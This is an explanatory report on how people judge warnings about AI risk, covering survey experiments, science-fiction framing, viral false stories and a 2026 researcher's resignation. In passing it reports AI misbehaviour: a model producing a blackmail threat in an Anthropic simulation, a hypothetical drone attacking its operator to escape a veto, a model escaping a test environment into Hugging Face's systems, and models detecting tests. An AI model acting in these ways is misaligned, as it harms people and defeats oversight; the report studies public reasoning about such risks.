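A survey experiment, unlike a poll, can show whether a company's name makes a particular warning more or less convincing. The closest one on AI is *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), which randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI saves energy, to read that it consumes as much as whole countries, or to read nothing. Half of those who read a message saw it attributed to a scientist and half to a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. People who read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5, and the table shows how far each message moved ratings from that average.

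| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content had a large effect on people and the source had almost none. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the source made a detectable difference to only one, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, that result could easily be chance. They cite an earlier experiment on home heating by Hafner and others, which also found that the messenger didn't matter, even though its four messengers differed in knowledge and trustworthiness.

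Affiliation may still matter. Neither a scientist nor a journalist has an obvious stake in how much electricity AI uses, and the journalist was reporting scientists' findings anyway, so readers had little reason to suspect one more than the other. A better test would attribute the same warning about loss of control to an AI company's executive, a former employee who gave up her shares, an academic, or a campaigner, and would measure belief in the risk separately from opinion of the speaker. No published study appears to have done that.

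Brodeur and colleagues also found that people who had read about AI's environmental impact said they were less likely to use it in future, by about 9 points. This bears on the marketing reading because it suggests that bad news about AI can put consumers off. But a defender of that reading could reply that heavy electricity use doesn't make a product sound impressive in the way that superintelligence does.

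Any effect of the source may also fade. Hovland and Weiss (1951) found that people discounted material from untrustworthy sources when they first read it, but over time stopped associating the content with its source. Someone who dismisses a chief executive's warning in September may remember by spring the claim that AI could wipe out humanity, but not who made it. That would be another way for a public that distrusts AI companies to come to share their fears.

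### Grants and donations

Academics and charities take money too, and the same test applies to them: would the speaker have reached and published this conclusion if it were false? Like the industry-sponsored researchers in Goldman's cancer-drug example, university researchers who depend on an AI company for grants or computing power have a reason to avoid embarrassing their sponsor, even if they are professors.

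Donors who fund AI safety create pressure in the other direction. They give because they think the danger is serious, and a charity set up to reduce extinction risk would struggle to tell them the risk is negligible. Donors also choose applicants who share their concerns, and people who aren't worried seldom apply. Such a charity would therefore be likely to issue warnings whether or not the danger is real, which makes its warnings weaker evidence. Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano both left OpenAI and founded nonprofits that work on AI risk. Kokotajlo's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere when he left, but weaker evidence about what his organisation publishes now.

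Funding doesn't make a result worthless. It matters less when the researchers would have been paid whatever they found, as with a permanent university salary, or when they committed in advance to publishing their findings. Funding can also make a result more credible when the funder would probably have preferred a different one, for example when a researcher on a company grant reports that the company's model evaded its safeguards, or when a charity whose donors worry about AI safety finds that a much-feared behaviour doesn't appear outside the laboratory.

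## Resemblance to science fiction

Readers judge an AI risk claim by its content as well as by the speaker's title, employer and donors, and many first notice whether it sounds like a film. A warning that machines may escape human control resembles the plot of *The Terminator*, in which an AI called Skynet sets out to exterminate humanity. Almost everyone knows some version of that plot. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films. The science-fiction heuristic is the habit of treating this resemblance as a sign of whether a claim is true. A familiar plot may make a claim seem either plausible or made up.

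### Easy to imagine, easy to dismiss

People tend to think an event is more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in 1973, and later experiments found that imagining an event can have the same effect. In 1985, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read the description. Those who struggled to imagine vaguer symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought it less likely. A failure of AI alignment is also hard for most people to imagine, and films make it easier to picture.

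Resemblance to science fiction can also make an AI warning less believable. Someone who knows that robots overthrow humanity in films may dismiss the warning as fiction, like time travel, or suspect that the speaker has been too influenced by television. Vigilant listeners check a claim against what they already believe, and many of their beliefs about AI come from fiction.

If ease of imagination matters more than dismissal, reminding people of robot films should make them more worried about AI, and so should a lurid name for the danger. If dismissal matters more, the reminder should make them less worried. Some people may also become more worried and others less, leaving the average unchanged, which researchers could easily mistake for no effect.

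Both effects can occur in the same person. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half before ChatGPT's launch and half after. They asked the students to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what they actually expected. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting. About a third used a science fiction title as shorthand, including one who described her bad future as "Like the Matrix!" The students found good futures harder to imagine, and these tended to resemble the present with improved devices, such as better vacuum cleaners.

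Only two students thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most of the others thought it contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. They tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, which implicitly dismisses warnings about the next decade. A few students reacted against the films' gloom and came to like AI more. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots. The interviews make this plausible but didn't test it, since no student heard the same concern in both a cinematic and a plain version.

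A British survey offers some support for the availability effect. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people. They showed eight short claims to those who had heard of AI, based on four hopes and four fears that recur in Western stories about intelligent machines. Respondents said which claims they had come across before, then rated their feelings about each claim and its likelihood on ten-point scales. The table counts answers within the three points at the relevant end of each scale.

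| Claim: AI might... | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| make us over-reliant on machines and replace people | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| please us so well that we prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
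| transform medicine so that we could live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| make our bodies more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The four best-known claims were also the four that most people thought likely. Familiarity may have made them seem likelier, or people may hear more about things that are likely to happen. The wording matters too, since "live forever" is a far more extreme prospect than "smarter weapons". Only 16% of people called the claim closest to a robot uprising unlikely, but its wording includes neither war nor robots, so it is a mild version of the plot.

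When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. People may well have got the idea of robots from films without remembering which ones. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which draws on workshops with more than 150 experts, points out that film and television need bodies on screen, which software running in a data centre lacks.

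### Experiments with killer robots and films

Many people who work on AI believe that films strongly influence opinion. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* quotes Timnit Gebru on pop culture's "huge power to shape peoples' thinking". The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, wondering whether anyone would fear them if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films.

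The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the idea in a survey experiment, which they published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarise on the website Good Authority. The experiment was about weapons that can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and defenders of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public.

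Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, to bring robots to mind, and half answered it afterwards. The experiment also compared the term "killer robots" with more neutral wording. Neither the label nor the reminder of science fiction had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier wording test, Carpenter had found that support for the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" was no different when the question described it as a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons.

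People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. Answering the film questions first strengthened this opposition, but only among the most devoted viewers. Their general opposition proves little, because people may choose films that suit their fears. The effect of question order is better evidence because the order was random, but it comes from a small part of the sample, where chance results are common. If it is real, it supports the availability effect among people who know the genre well.

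The null result for everybody else is limited because the people who got no reminder had also grown up with films like *The Terminator*. The experiment shows that a list of titles and a lurid label have little effect on people who already know the story, but it can't show what Americans would think if the story had never existed. The open-ended answers Young and Carpenter collected are better evidence on that question. Few people gave science fiction as a reason for their fears, and most raised moral or tactical objections. The experiment also measured opposition to a weapon, and a person can oppose one without believing that AI will escape control.

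Other studies haven't found a simple effect either. The psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film. The first group came away with a clearer, though not necessarily more accurate, understanding of humanoid robots. Obozintsev gave American students articles that presented AI as social progress, as a Pandora's box or Frankenstein's monster, or as both. The frightening version had no discernible effect by itself, and the combined version produced stronger positive emotions. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,035 Americans, found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art and also more likely to think that image generators would take jobs.

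Fiction may influence what people think is justified more than what they think is true. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) describes three experiments in which dystopian stories made radical political action seem more legitimate without reducing trust in government. Those stories are about tyranny, so the result may not apply to AI.

Researchers could test the two effects by giving all participants the same claim about loss of control, adding a comparison with *The Terminator* for half of them, and asking how likely the claim is. They should also measure how much the answers vary, in case the comparison convinces some readers and puts off others. No such experiment seems to have been published, and Bode (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, noted that researchers know relatively little about whether stories about AI influence the public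 at all. People who mention *The Terminator* in their warnings, as Jacob Coxon did, are therefore guessing about its effect.

### Does it matter if a model "thinks"?

Robots in films want things and scheme to get them. Reporters make real systems sound similar when they write that a model "thinks" or "decides". Critics say this anthropomorphic language, which attributes human qualities to something that isn't human, inflates both hopes and fears. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this claim in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, published in June 2026.

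Between January and May 2026, researchers recruited Americans with no background in computer science and randomly gave each of them one of five reading packets. Every packet contained seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles. Two packets explained large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two explained recommendation systems, which suggest films or purchases. The two packets on each topic had the same content in different words. For example, some participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind these models.

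The fifth packet, which Hou and colleagues call "Doomsday", was openly alarming. It contained a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's report on a simulation in which its model Claude produced a blackmail threat against an executive.

Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans may lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, leaving 815 people.

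Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means that the data are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it does. They treated anything below 3 as inconclusive. When they combined the data for the two technologies, 12 of 13 measures favoured no effect of anthropomorphic wording, with factors between about 4 and 9. The factor for loss of control was 7. The remaining measure, on whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The evidence was weaker for language models alone, and the result for loss of control was also inconclusive there.

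The table shows how far average answers moved on three of the measures, each on a scale four points wide. Positive numbers mean a better opinion of AI's effect on society, more confidence in testing, or more agreement that humans may lose control.

| Packet | People | Effect on society | Safety testing | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, anthropomorphic | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
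| Language models, plain | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, anthropomorphic | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Doomsday | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

After reading, people who read the doomsday text rated AI's effect on society worse by a tenth of the scale (Bayes factor about 147,000) and became somewhat less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). The questionnaire could therefore detect a change of opinion after a single sitting, which makes the null result for wording more convincing.

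Hou and colleagues found no clear change in Doomsday readers' views on loss of control, even though their packet was largely about that danger. This is probably because the questions changed. To avoid repetition, the team asked fairly mild questions before the reading, such as whether AI may become harder to override, and starker ones afterwards, such as whether humans may be unable to turn it off. Agreement therefore fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points among Doomsday readers, compared with about 0.7 among people who read about recommendation systems. The groups had started with similar levels of agreement, so Doomsday readers probably did become more worried about losing control relative to the others, but Hou and colleagues don't report a test of that comparison.

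Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, to see whether people pick up anthropomorphic language from what they read. Doomsday readers used more such language afterwards. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor they give, 2.67, is inconclusive by their own standard.

The experiment can't rule out a gradual effect from years of reading that AI "wants" and "knows". The Doomsday result also can't show that resemblance to a film is persuasive, because that packet also contained arguments, test results and a famous scientist. Still, replacing "thinks" with "processes" in a single article is unlikely to change how readers see AI.

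### Two stories that fitted the plot

Resemblance to a film may have more influence on what news outlets publish than on what readers believe. In 2017 and again in 2023, outlets around the world ran a false story about AI that resembled a film plot.

The first began with *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper that Mike Lewis, Dhruv Batra and colleagues at Facebook published in June 2017. They had built programs that negotiated over how to divide books, hats and balls. The programs learned from thousands of negotiations between people, then practised against each other for points. The points depended on the deal, not on good English, so the language drifted into lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". Because Lewis and colleagues wanted software that could negotiate with humans, they stopped updating one of the two programs during practice. They explained in the paper that updating both "led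 to divergence from human language".

In July, *Fast Company* ran an article on the drift with a headline about whether people should stop AI from inventing its own languages. By the end of the month, other outlets were presenting it as a crisis. One headline was "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language", and another writer asked whether humans had just created Frankenstein. Batra replied on Facebook that the coverage was "clickbaity and irresponsible". He wrote that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI, because if it were, researchers would be shutting one down every time they stopped a program.

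It was true that the programs had drifted away from English and that the researchers had intervened, but the panic and danger that made the story resemble a film were invented. A reporter could have caught the mistake by reading the paper, which had been free online for about six weeks.

That check would have failed in the second case because the original statement was wrong. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's head of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's write-up, he described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites. When the operator withheld permission to attack, the drone killed the operator. After the scoring was changed to penalise this, the drone destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. In its heading for the passage,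 the society asked whether Skynet was already here.

In early June 2023, *Vice*, the *Guardian* and many other outlets reported that an AI drone had killed its operator in a simulated test, repeating what a senior US Air Force officer, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, had apparently said. But an Air Force spokesperson told *Insider* that no such simulation had taken place. Hamilton then told the Royal Aeronautical Society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

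A call to the organisation that had supposedly run the test exposed this story. A reporter could also have asked for the date, the name of the software or a written report, all of which a real test would have had. They could have asked, too, why a programmer would have put the operator into the simulation as something the drone could destroy. A simulated drone can't attack its operator otherwise, and the write-up didn't give a reason.

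Hamilton's correction removed a piece of evidence but didn't refute the underlying argument that a system rewarded only for hitting targets may treat a human veto as an obstacle. People who had been convinced only by the test should have gone back to their earlier view when it turned out to be imaginary, but those who had already found the argument convincing before the conference had no reason to change their minds.

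Editors' preference for exciting stories can make film-like news less reliable, even if film-like events are no rarer than others. Suppose reporters hear 20 film-like stories about AI and 20 dull ones, and half of each kind are true. Editors print all the true stories. They also print five of the false film-like stories, because they are less willing to delay exciting news for more checking, but only one of the false dull ones. Then 10 of the 15 published film-like stories are true (67%), compared with 10 of the 11 dull ones (91%). The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a reader might reasonably want more confirmation for a report of a killer drone than for a report of a faulty spreadsheet. The reasoning applies to reports of past events, and much less to forecasts, which nobody can confirm before publication.

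### "This is science fiction, therefore false"

A claim's resemblance to fiction counts against it only if false claims resemble fiction more often than true ones do. That is doubtful for AI, because storytellers have covered nearly every possibility. The Royal Society traces intelligent machines back to the golden attendants in the *Iliad*, who serve their maker faithfully, and robot rebellion to *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot". Carpenter (2013) points out in *Beyond Robopocalypticism* that even fiction about lethal robots varies greatly and doesn't always end in an uprising. Hopeful stories about AI are less common than frightening ones, but they include long lives free of disease, perfect companions and freedom from work. A reader who rejects Hinton's warning because it resembles science fiction should, by the same rule, reject Demis Hassabis's forecast of an end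 to disease and almost every other claim about what AI could do.

A claim can resemble fiction and still be true. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, 31 years before the first real ones. In 2026, an OpenAI model got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, which sounds at least as cinematic as Hamilton's drone. These examples aren't a reason to believe a claim because it resembles fiction, since people remember Wells's bombs and forget the many inventions in novels that never arrived.

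Screenwriters choose plots that will hold an audience. One of Vicsek and Pinter's students said that films need conflict and so are "not painting the future". If writers pay little attention to how probable a plot is, its appearance in their work is weak evidence for or against it happening, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Resemblance to science fiction is a better reason to doubt a claim when the claim copies a film's details. A prediction that AI will build humanoid soldiers, come to hate its makers and attack on a single day requires several things to all happen, so it must be less likely than the general claim that people may lose control of an AI system. Writers add such details because a story needs a villain. It is also a mistake to think that the danger depends on these details, as people do when they assume that an AI would have to be conscious to do harm.

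Resemblance also matters when the speaker took the claim from fiction. Someone who expects a machine uprising only because they saw one on screen adds no evidence for it, just as Goldman's blind follower adds none for what the guru says. The claim could still be true, but it needs other support, which a listener can look for by asking the speaker to make the case without mentioning a film. Hamilton could have done so, because his argument about points and vetoes doesn't depend on Skynet. The writer who compared two programs negotiating over hats to Frankenstein would have had little argument left without the comparison.

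AI systems can also borrow from fiction. Language models learn from text that includes stories about rebellious machines, so a chatbot that says it wants to be free may be continuing a familiar plot. Such a statement is weak evidence that the system has any lasting goal. But if the system also uses real passwords, the damage is real even if it was imitating a story, and investigators should examine what it did before considering what it wrote.

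## Repetition, popularity and party signals: the September 2026 resignation from Anthropic

People also judge a claim by how often they hear it and by who else seems to believe it. A warning about AI that they hear on the evening news, in a friend's message and in a senator's interview feels better supported than one they hear only once, even if all three go back to a single social media post. When politicians take up the warning, people also judge it by those politicians' party. In September 2026 all of this happened within about ten days, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

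### How agreement feeds on itself

In an information cascade, people go along with earlier verdicts and set aside their own evidence. This can happen even if they are neither lazy nor gullible. Suppose four people, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dina, say in turn whether a claim is true. Each starts out thinking it equally likely to be true or false, and has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way two times in three. They hear each other's verdicts but never see each other's evidence.

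Ana's evidence favours the claim, so she says "true". Ben's does too, so he agrees. If his evidence had gone against the claim, it would have cancelled out Ana's, and we assume he would then have trusted his own and said "false". Chloe's evidence is against the claim, but she can infer from their answers that Ana and Ben both had evidence for it. Each piece in favour doubles the odds and each piece against halves them, so starting from even odds, she arrives at 1 × 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1 in favour, and says "true".

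Dina's evidence is also against the claim. She has heard three people say "true", but Chloe would have said it whatever her evidence was, so Dina learns nothing from Chloe's verdict. That leaves Ana's and Ben's evidence in favour and Dina's own against. The odds are again 2 to 1, or 67%, so Dina rationally says "true" as well, despite her own evidence.

Four people now agree, although their evidence is evenly divided. Anyone who could see all of it would give the claim a 50% chance of being true. An onlooker who treats the four verdicts as independent will put the chance at 94% (odds of 16 to 1). One who understands how the verdicts came about will count only Ana's and Ben's, and will stay at 80% (4 to 1) even if another thousand people agree.

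A cascade can spread either a true claim or a false one. In this example, a true claim is more likely to spread, because Ana and Ben will both have favourable evidence in four cases out of nine if the claim is true and in one out of nine if it is false. But everyone from Chloe onwards keeps useful evidence to themselves. If Chloe had shared her evidence as well as her conclusion, Dina would have been undecided.

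The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related process, the availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep repeating it, and they repeat it because it seems plausible. Repetition brings the danger to mind more easily, so the process depends less on reasoning than on the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein added that some people voice the belief, or keep quiet about their doubts, to stay on good terms with others. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the original belief doesn't have to be false. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no reason to find him more credible than people who gave earlier warnings to fewer readers.

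### Five warnings since 2023

Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that his argument was more specific than the headlines. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate against the pressure of competition, but he didn't call it fake. He argued that researchers keep working despite seeing the hazards because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone.

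Lichtenberg counts at least four notable earlier warnings from inside the industry and suggests that Coxon's differed from them more in reach and political timing than in argument. The table lists Lichtenberg's figures alongside those from other sources.

| Warning | Main point | Lichtenberg's figure | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, May 2023 | Human-level AI may come much sooner than he had thought | None | None |
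| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had lost out to "shiny products" | 6.1 million views | None |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | The world faces several linked crises | About 1 million views | Over 7 million views |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | The world needs tools for pacing AI research | Over 1,100 signatures | 1,134, later 1,171 |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | Companies are racing towards superintelligence and risking everyone's lives | Over 100 million views | 115 to 150 million views |

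The comparison with Sharma is the least reliable. Lichtenberg's figure of 1 million views for Sharma's post covers the first 48 hours, and The American Bazaar reported a similar early count. But The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* gives more than 7 million. By that count, Coxon's post had about 14 to 21 times as many views as Sharma's, rather than 100 times or more. Lichtenberg doesn't say when he took the count for Leike. A fair comparison would use the same number of days for each post, though Coxon's would very likely still lead.

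Readers can also easily mistake the number of views for the number of people. The Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, put the posts' reach at more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, and one person who sees a post several times can add several views. A view doesn't show that anyone agreed with the post or finished reading it.

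Hinton has no view count because his warning reached the public through a *New York Times* interview. Lichtenberg calls him a Nobel laureate, but Hinton didn't win the prize until October 2024, so readers in May 2023 couldn't use it to judge his warning.

The warnings also differed in content more than Lichtenberg suggests. He calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but the sentence he quotes is a complaint about priorities at one company. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril "not just" from AI, and Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* lists bioterrorism among his other worries. His letter had footnotes and ended with a poem, which PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* found very funny. Coxon's message was easier to repeat because he named two companies, a deadline and an outcome in a few sentences.

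The staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was more cautious. Its signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Stan (2026) kept that distinction in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, but ABC13 Houston ran a CNN wire story under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Readers who saw only that headline would have thought the staff had already decided that AI development should slow down, which the letter leaves open.

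Lichtenberg argues that Coxon's post spread so much further mainly because the public was already angry about data centres. Opinion had turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September several pollsters had found large majorities opposed to having one nearby. Forlini (2026), also writing for Fortune, adds in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the Hugging Face incident that summer had given people a concrete example. Luck may also have contributed, since a post can reach millions if a few large accounts happen to share it in its first hour, while a similar post goes largely unnoticed.

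None of these explanations depends on whether Coxon was right, so the number of views is barely evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Lichtenberg warns that a cascade can create the appearance of more agreement than exists, yet he also writes that the "wisdom of crowds" is speaking loudly. But most of the people who saw Coxon's post had no separate evidence about superintelligence and were all reading the same few sentences.

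### How each side read the cues

Coxon's supporters and critics largely agreed on the facts about him. They disagreed about which facts mattered.

| Cue | In his favour | Against him |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Three years at two leading companies | Four months at Anthropic |
| Money | Left before his Anthropic shares vested | Kept his OpenAI shares |
| Colleagues | Three Anthropic researchers backed him publicly | They share an employer and an outlook |
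| Comparison with *The Terminator* | Gives people a picture they understand | Makes the warning sound like fiction |
| No detailed mechanism | Nobody can document the future | An insider should have something to show |

The technology writer Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, joked that four months is barely long enough to get to know the lunch menu. It is a short time in which to judge whether a company behaves responsibly, and Coxon was more careful on that question in an interview than in his post. He told Axios, in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he feared what the pressure would lead to later. But much of his post was about what his colleagues believed, and four months at Anthropic and most of three years at OpenAI were plenty of time to learn that.

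Coxon also told Axios that Anthropic employees have to stay six months before their shares vest. Leaving early was a costly signal, since he could have posted the same words two months later and kept the shares. He said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, which is true, but he had shares in OpenAI, which was also preparing to sell shares to the public. He could still profit if frightening warnings raise the value of AI companies, as the marketing explanation supposes, or lose money if they bring strict regulation. He still made a sacrifice, but his OpenAI shares make it less clear-cut.

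Coxon had claimed both that people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone and that they are right. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the next day that "we really do earnestly believe" it, and his colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, also backed him. Their statements are strong evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but add much less on whether that belief is correct, since these researchers work together, read the same research and may have talked each other into the same view.

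Hubinger's other statement deserved more attention than his estimate of over 10%. He wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for solving alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one. His job makes him unusually well placed to know this, and the admission is unflattering to his employer. It shows that the people responsible for solving the problem haven't done so, but not that the problem will prove fatal.

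An outsider can't easily tell whether colleagues who speak up one after another are copying each other or had all held the view privately and were waiting for somebody to go first. Forlini thinks Coxon may have given other researchers an opening to speak. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the staff letter. He hoped it would create "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. Unlike in a cascade, where people hide their evidence, the first speaker here may encourage others to reveal theirs. Hubinger revealed evidence when he remarked on the missing plan, but not when he gave a percentage without an argument.

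Coxon said that AI development "doesn't look that different from" *The Terminator*, according to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026). The film helped people talk about the danger. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, spoke of "the Terminator risk", and a Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that people relate to the film. It may also have encouraged critics to attack a claim Coxon hadn't made. Bode writes that Coxon's main fear is that software has "gone sentient" and is thinking about killing every human being. The Coxon posts reporters quoted are about systems that will "soon be superhuman", able to hack anything and acquire power and resources. Coxon told Axios that models know when researchers are testing them, but a model can detect a test without being sentient.

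### Complaints about the coverage

Forlini said the most essential question was what the public was supposed to do about the danger. Coxon hadn't identified a project to shut down, proposed a law, or produced e-mails or screenshots. Forlini quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting" and feared that general alarm would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle, because he had revealed only what was already public.

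The demand for documents is fair where Coxon accused companies of acting irresponsibly, since an insider who makes that charge can usually describe an incident. It is less fair when applied to the forecast, because no leaked e-mail could establish what a future system will do, though test results or a worked-out argument would have helped. Forlini's own question is a separate one, since a warning can be correct even if the person who gives it has no remedy. Some proposals were available anyway, as the staff letter had included a specific request six weeks earlier, and within days Amodei called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing down.

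Forlini also defended Coxon, giving him credit for the shares and rejecting the view that he had done more harm than good. The Next Web's writer defended the decision to report Hubinger's number without vouching for it, arguing that a personal probability for an unprecedented event is news when the person in charge of the problem gives it under his own name, even though it isn't a measurement. This is a good defence of the first report, but it doesn't excuse two weeks of repeating the number without examining it.

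Ioan Marc Jones (2026) makes that complaint in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, writing that journalists "parrot the round numbers" and seldom ask for evidence. He goes too far when he also says there is no evidence for the mechanism behind Hubinger's fear, in which AI systems improve themselves. The 1,171 signatories of the staff letter wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. That belief might be mistaken, but it concerns work that many of the signatories do every day, and a reporter could have asked to see the results behind it.

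News reports also introduced errors as they repeated the estimate. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, but on ABC's evening news David Muir attributed his estimate to "a former AI researcher", a description that fits Coxon. Elsewhere, "more than 10%" became "roughly 10%". These errors are small, but viewers who heard the figure attributed in two different ways could easily have thought two people had reached it independently.

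Bode's criticism is the harshest. He argues that Coxon and others offered "zero evidence" and that the press welcomed a doomsday story because it brought in clicks without challenging anybody powerful. On Fox News, Coxon had said that Donald Trump could be a great person to make a deal with China, and had agreed with Trump that doomsday scenarios about global warming were overplayed. Bode takes these remarks as a sign that Coxon might not be a reliable narrator, and complains that no journalist asked how Coxon had voted.

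Coxon's remark about the climate is some evidence about his judgement, since it suggests how he weighs the science on another large risk. His vote is much weaker evidence. He may also have chosen his words to suit his audience, because anyone who wants an agreement between Washington and Beijing has a reason to flatter the president who would have to negotiate it.

Conservatives also attacked the coverage. Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) criticised NBC's Savannah Guthrie for opening a programme with the words "Doomsday warning!" and compared Muir's introduction to a news clip in a disaster film. It accused the networks of broadcasting "forecasts, not facts" and of setting Trump against the "big brains". Bode thought the press was protecting the powerful, while the Fox column portrayed it as stirring up panic against the president, but both objected to alarming predictions backed by little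 evidence. Hugh Linehan's *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026), in the *Irish Times*, complained more mildly that the coverage had left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

### What party leaders told their voters

Many voters settle technical questions by looking at their party leaders' positions. This is reasonable for people who share those leaders' aims and lack time to study the subject. This shortcut divides the public only if the leaders disagree, and at first they didn't. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", while Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development.

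Cruz and Sanders agree on so little that party interest is an unlikely explanation for their shared alarm, which makes it a better cue than alarm from two senators on the same side. It is still weak evidence about AI, because both men were reacting to the same warnings and neither had tested a model. Lichtenberg sees their response as a shift in the Overton window, the range of positions that politicians can safely hold. He may well be right, but such a shift would not make the warnings more likely to be true.

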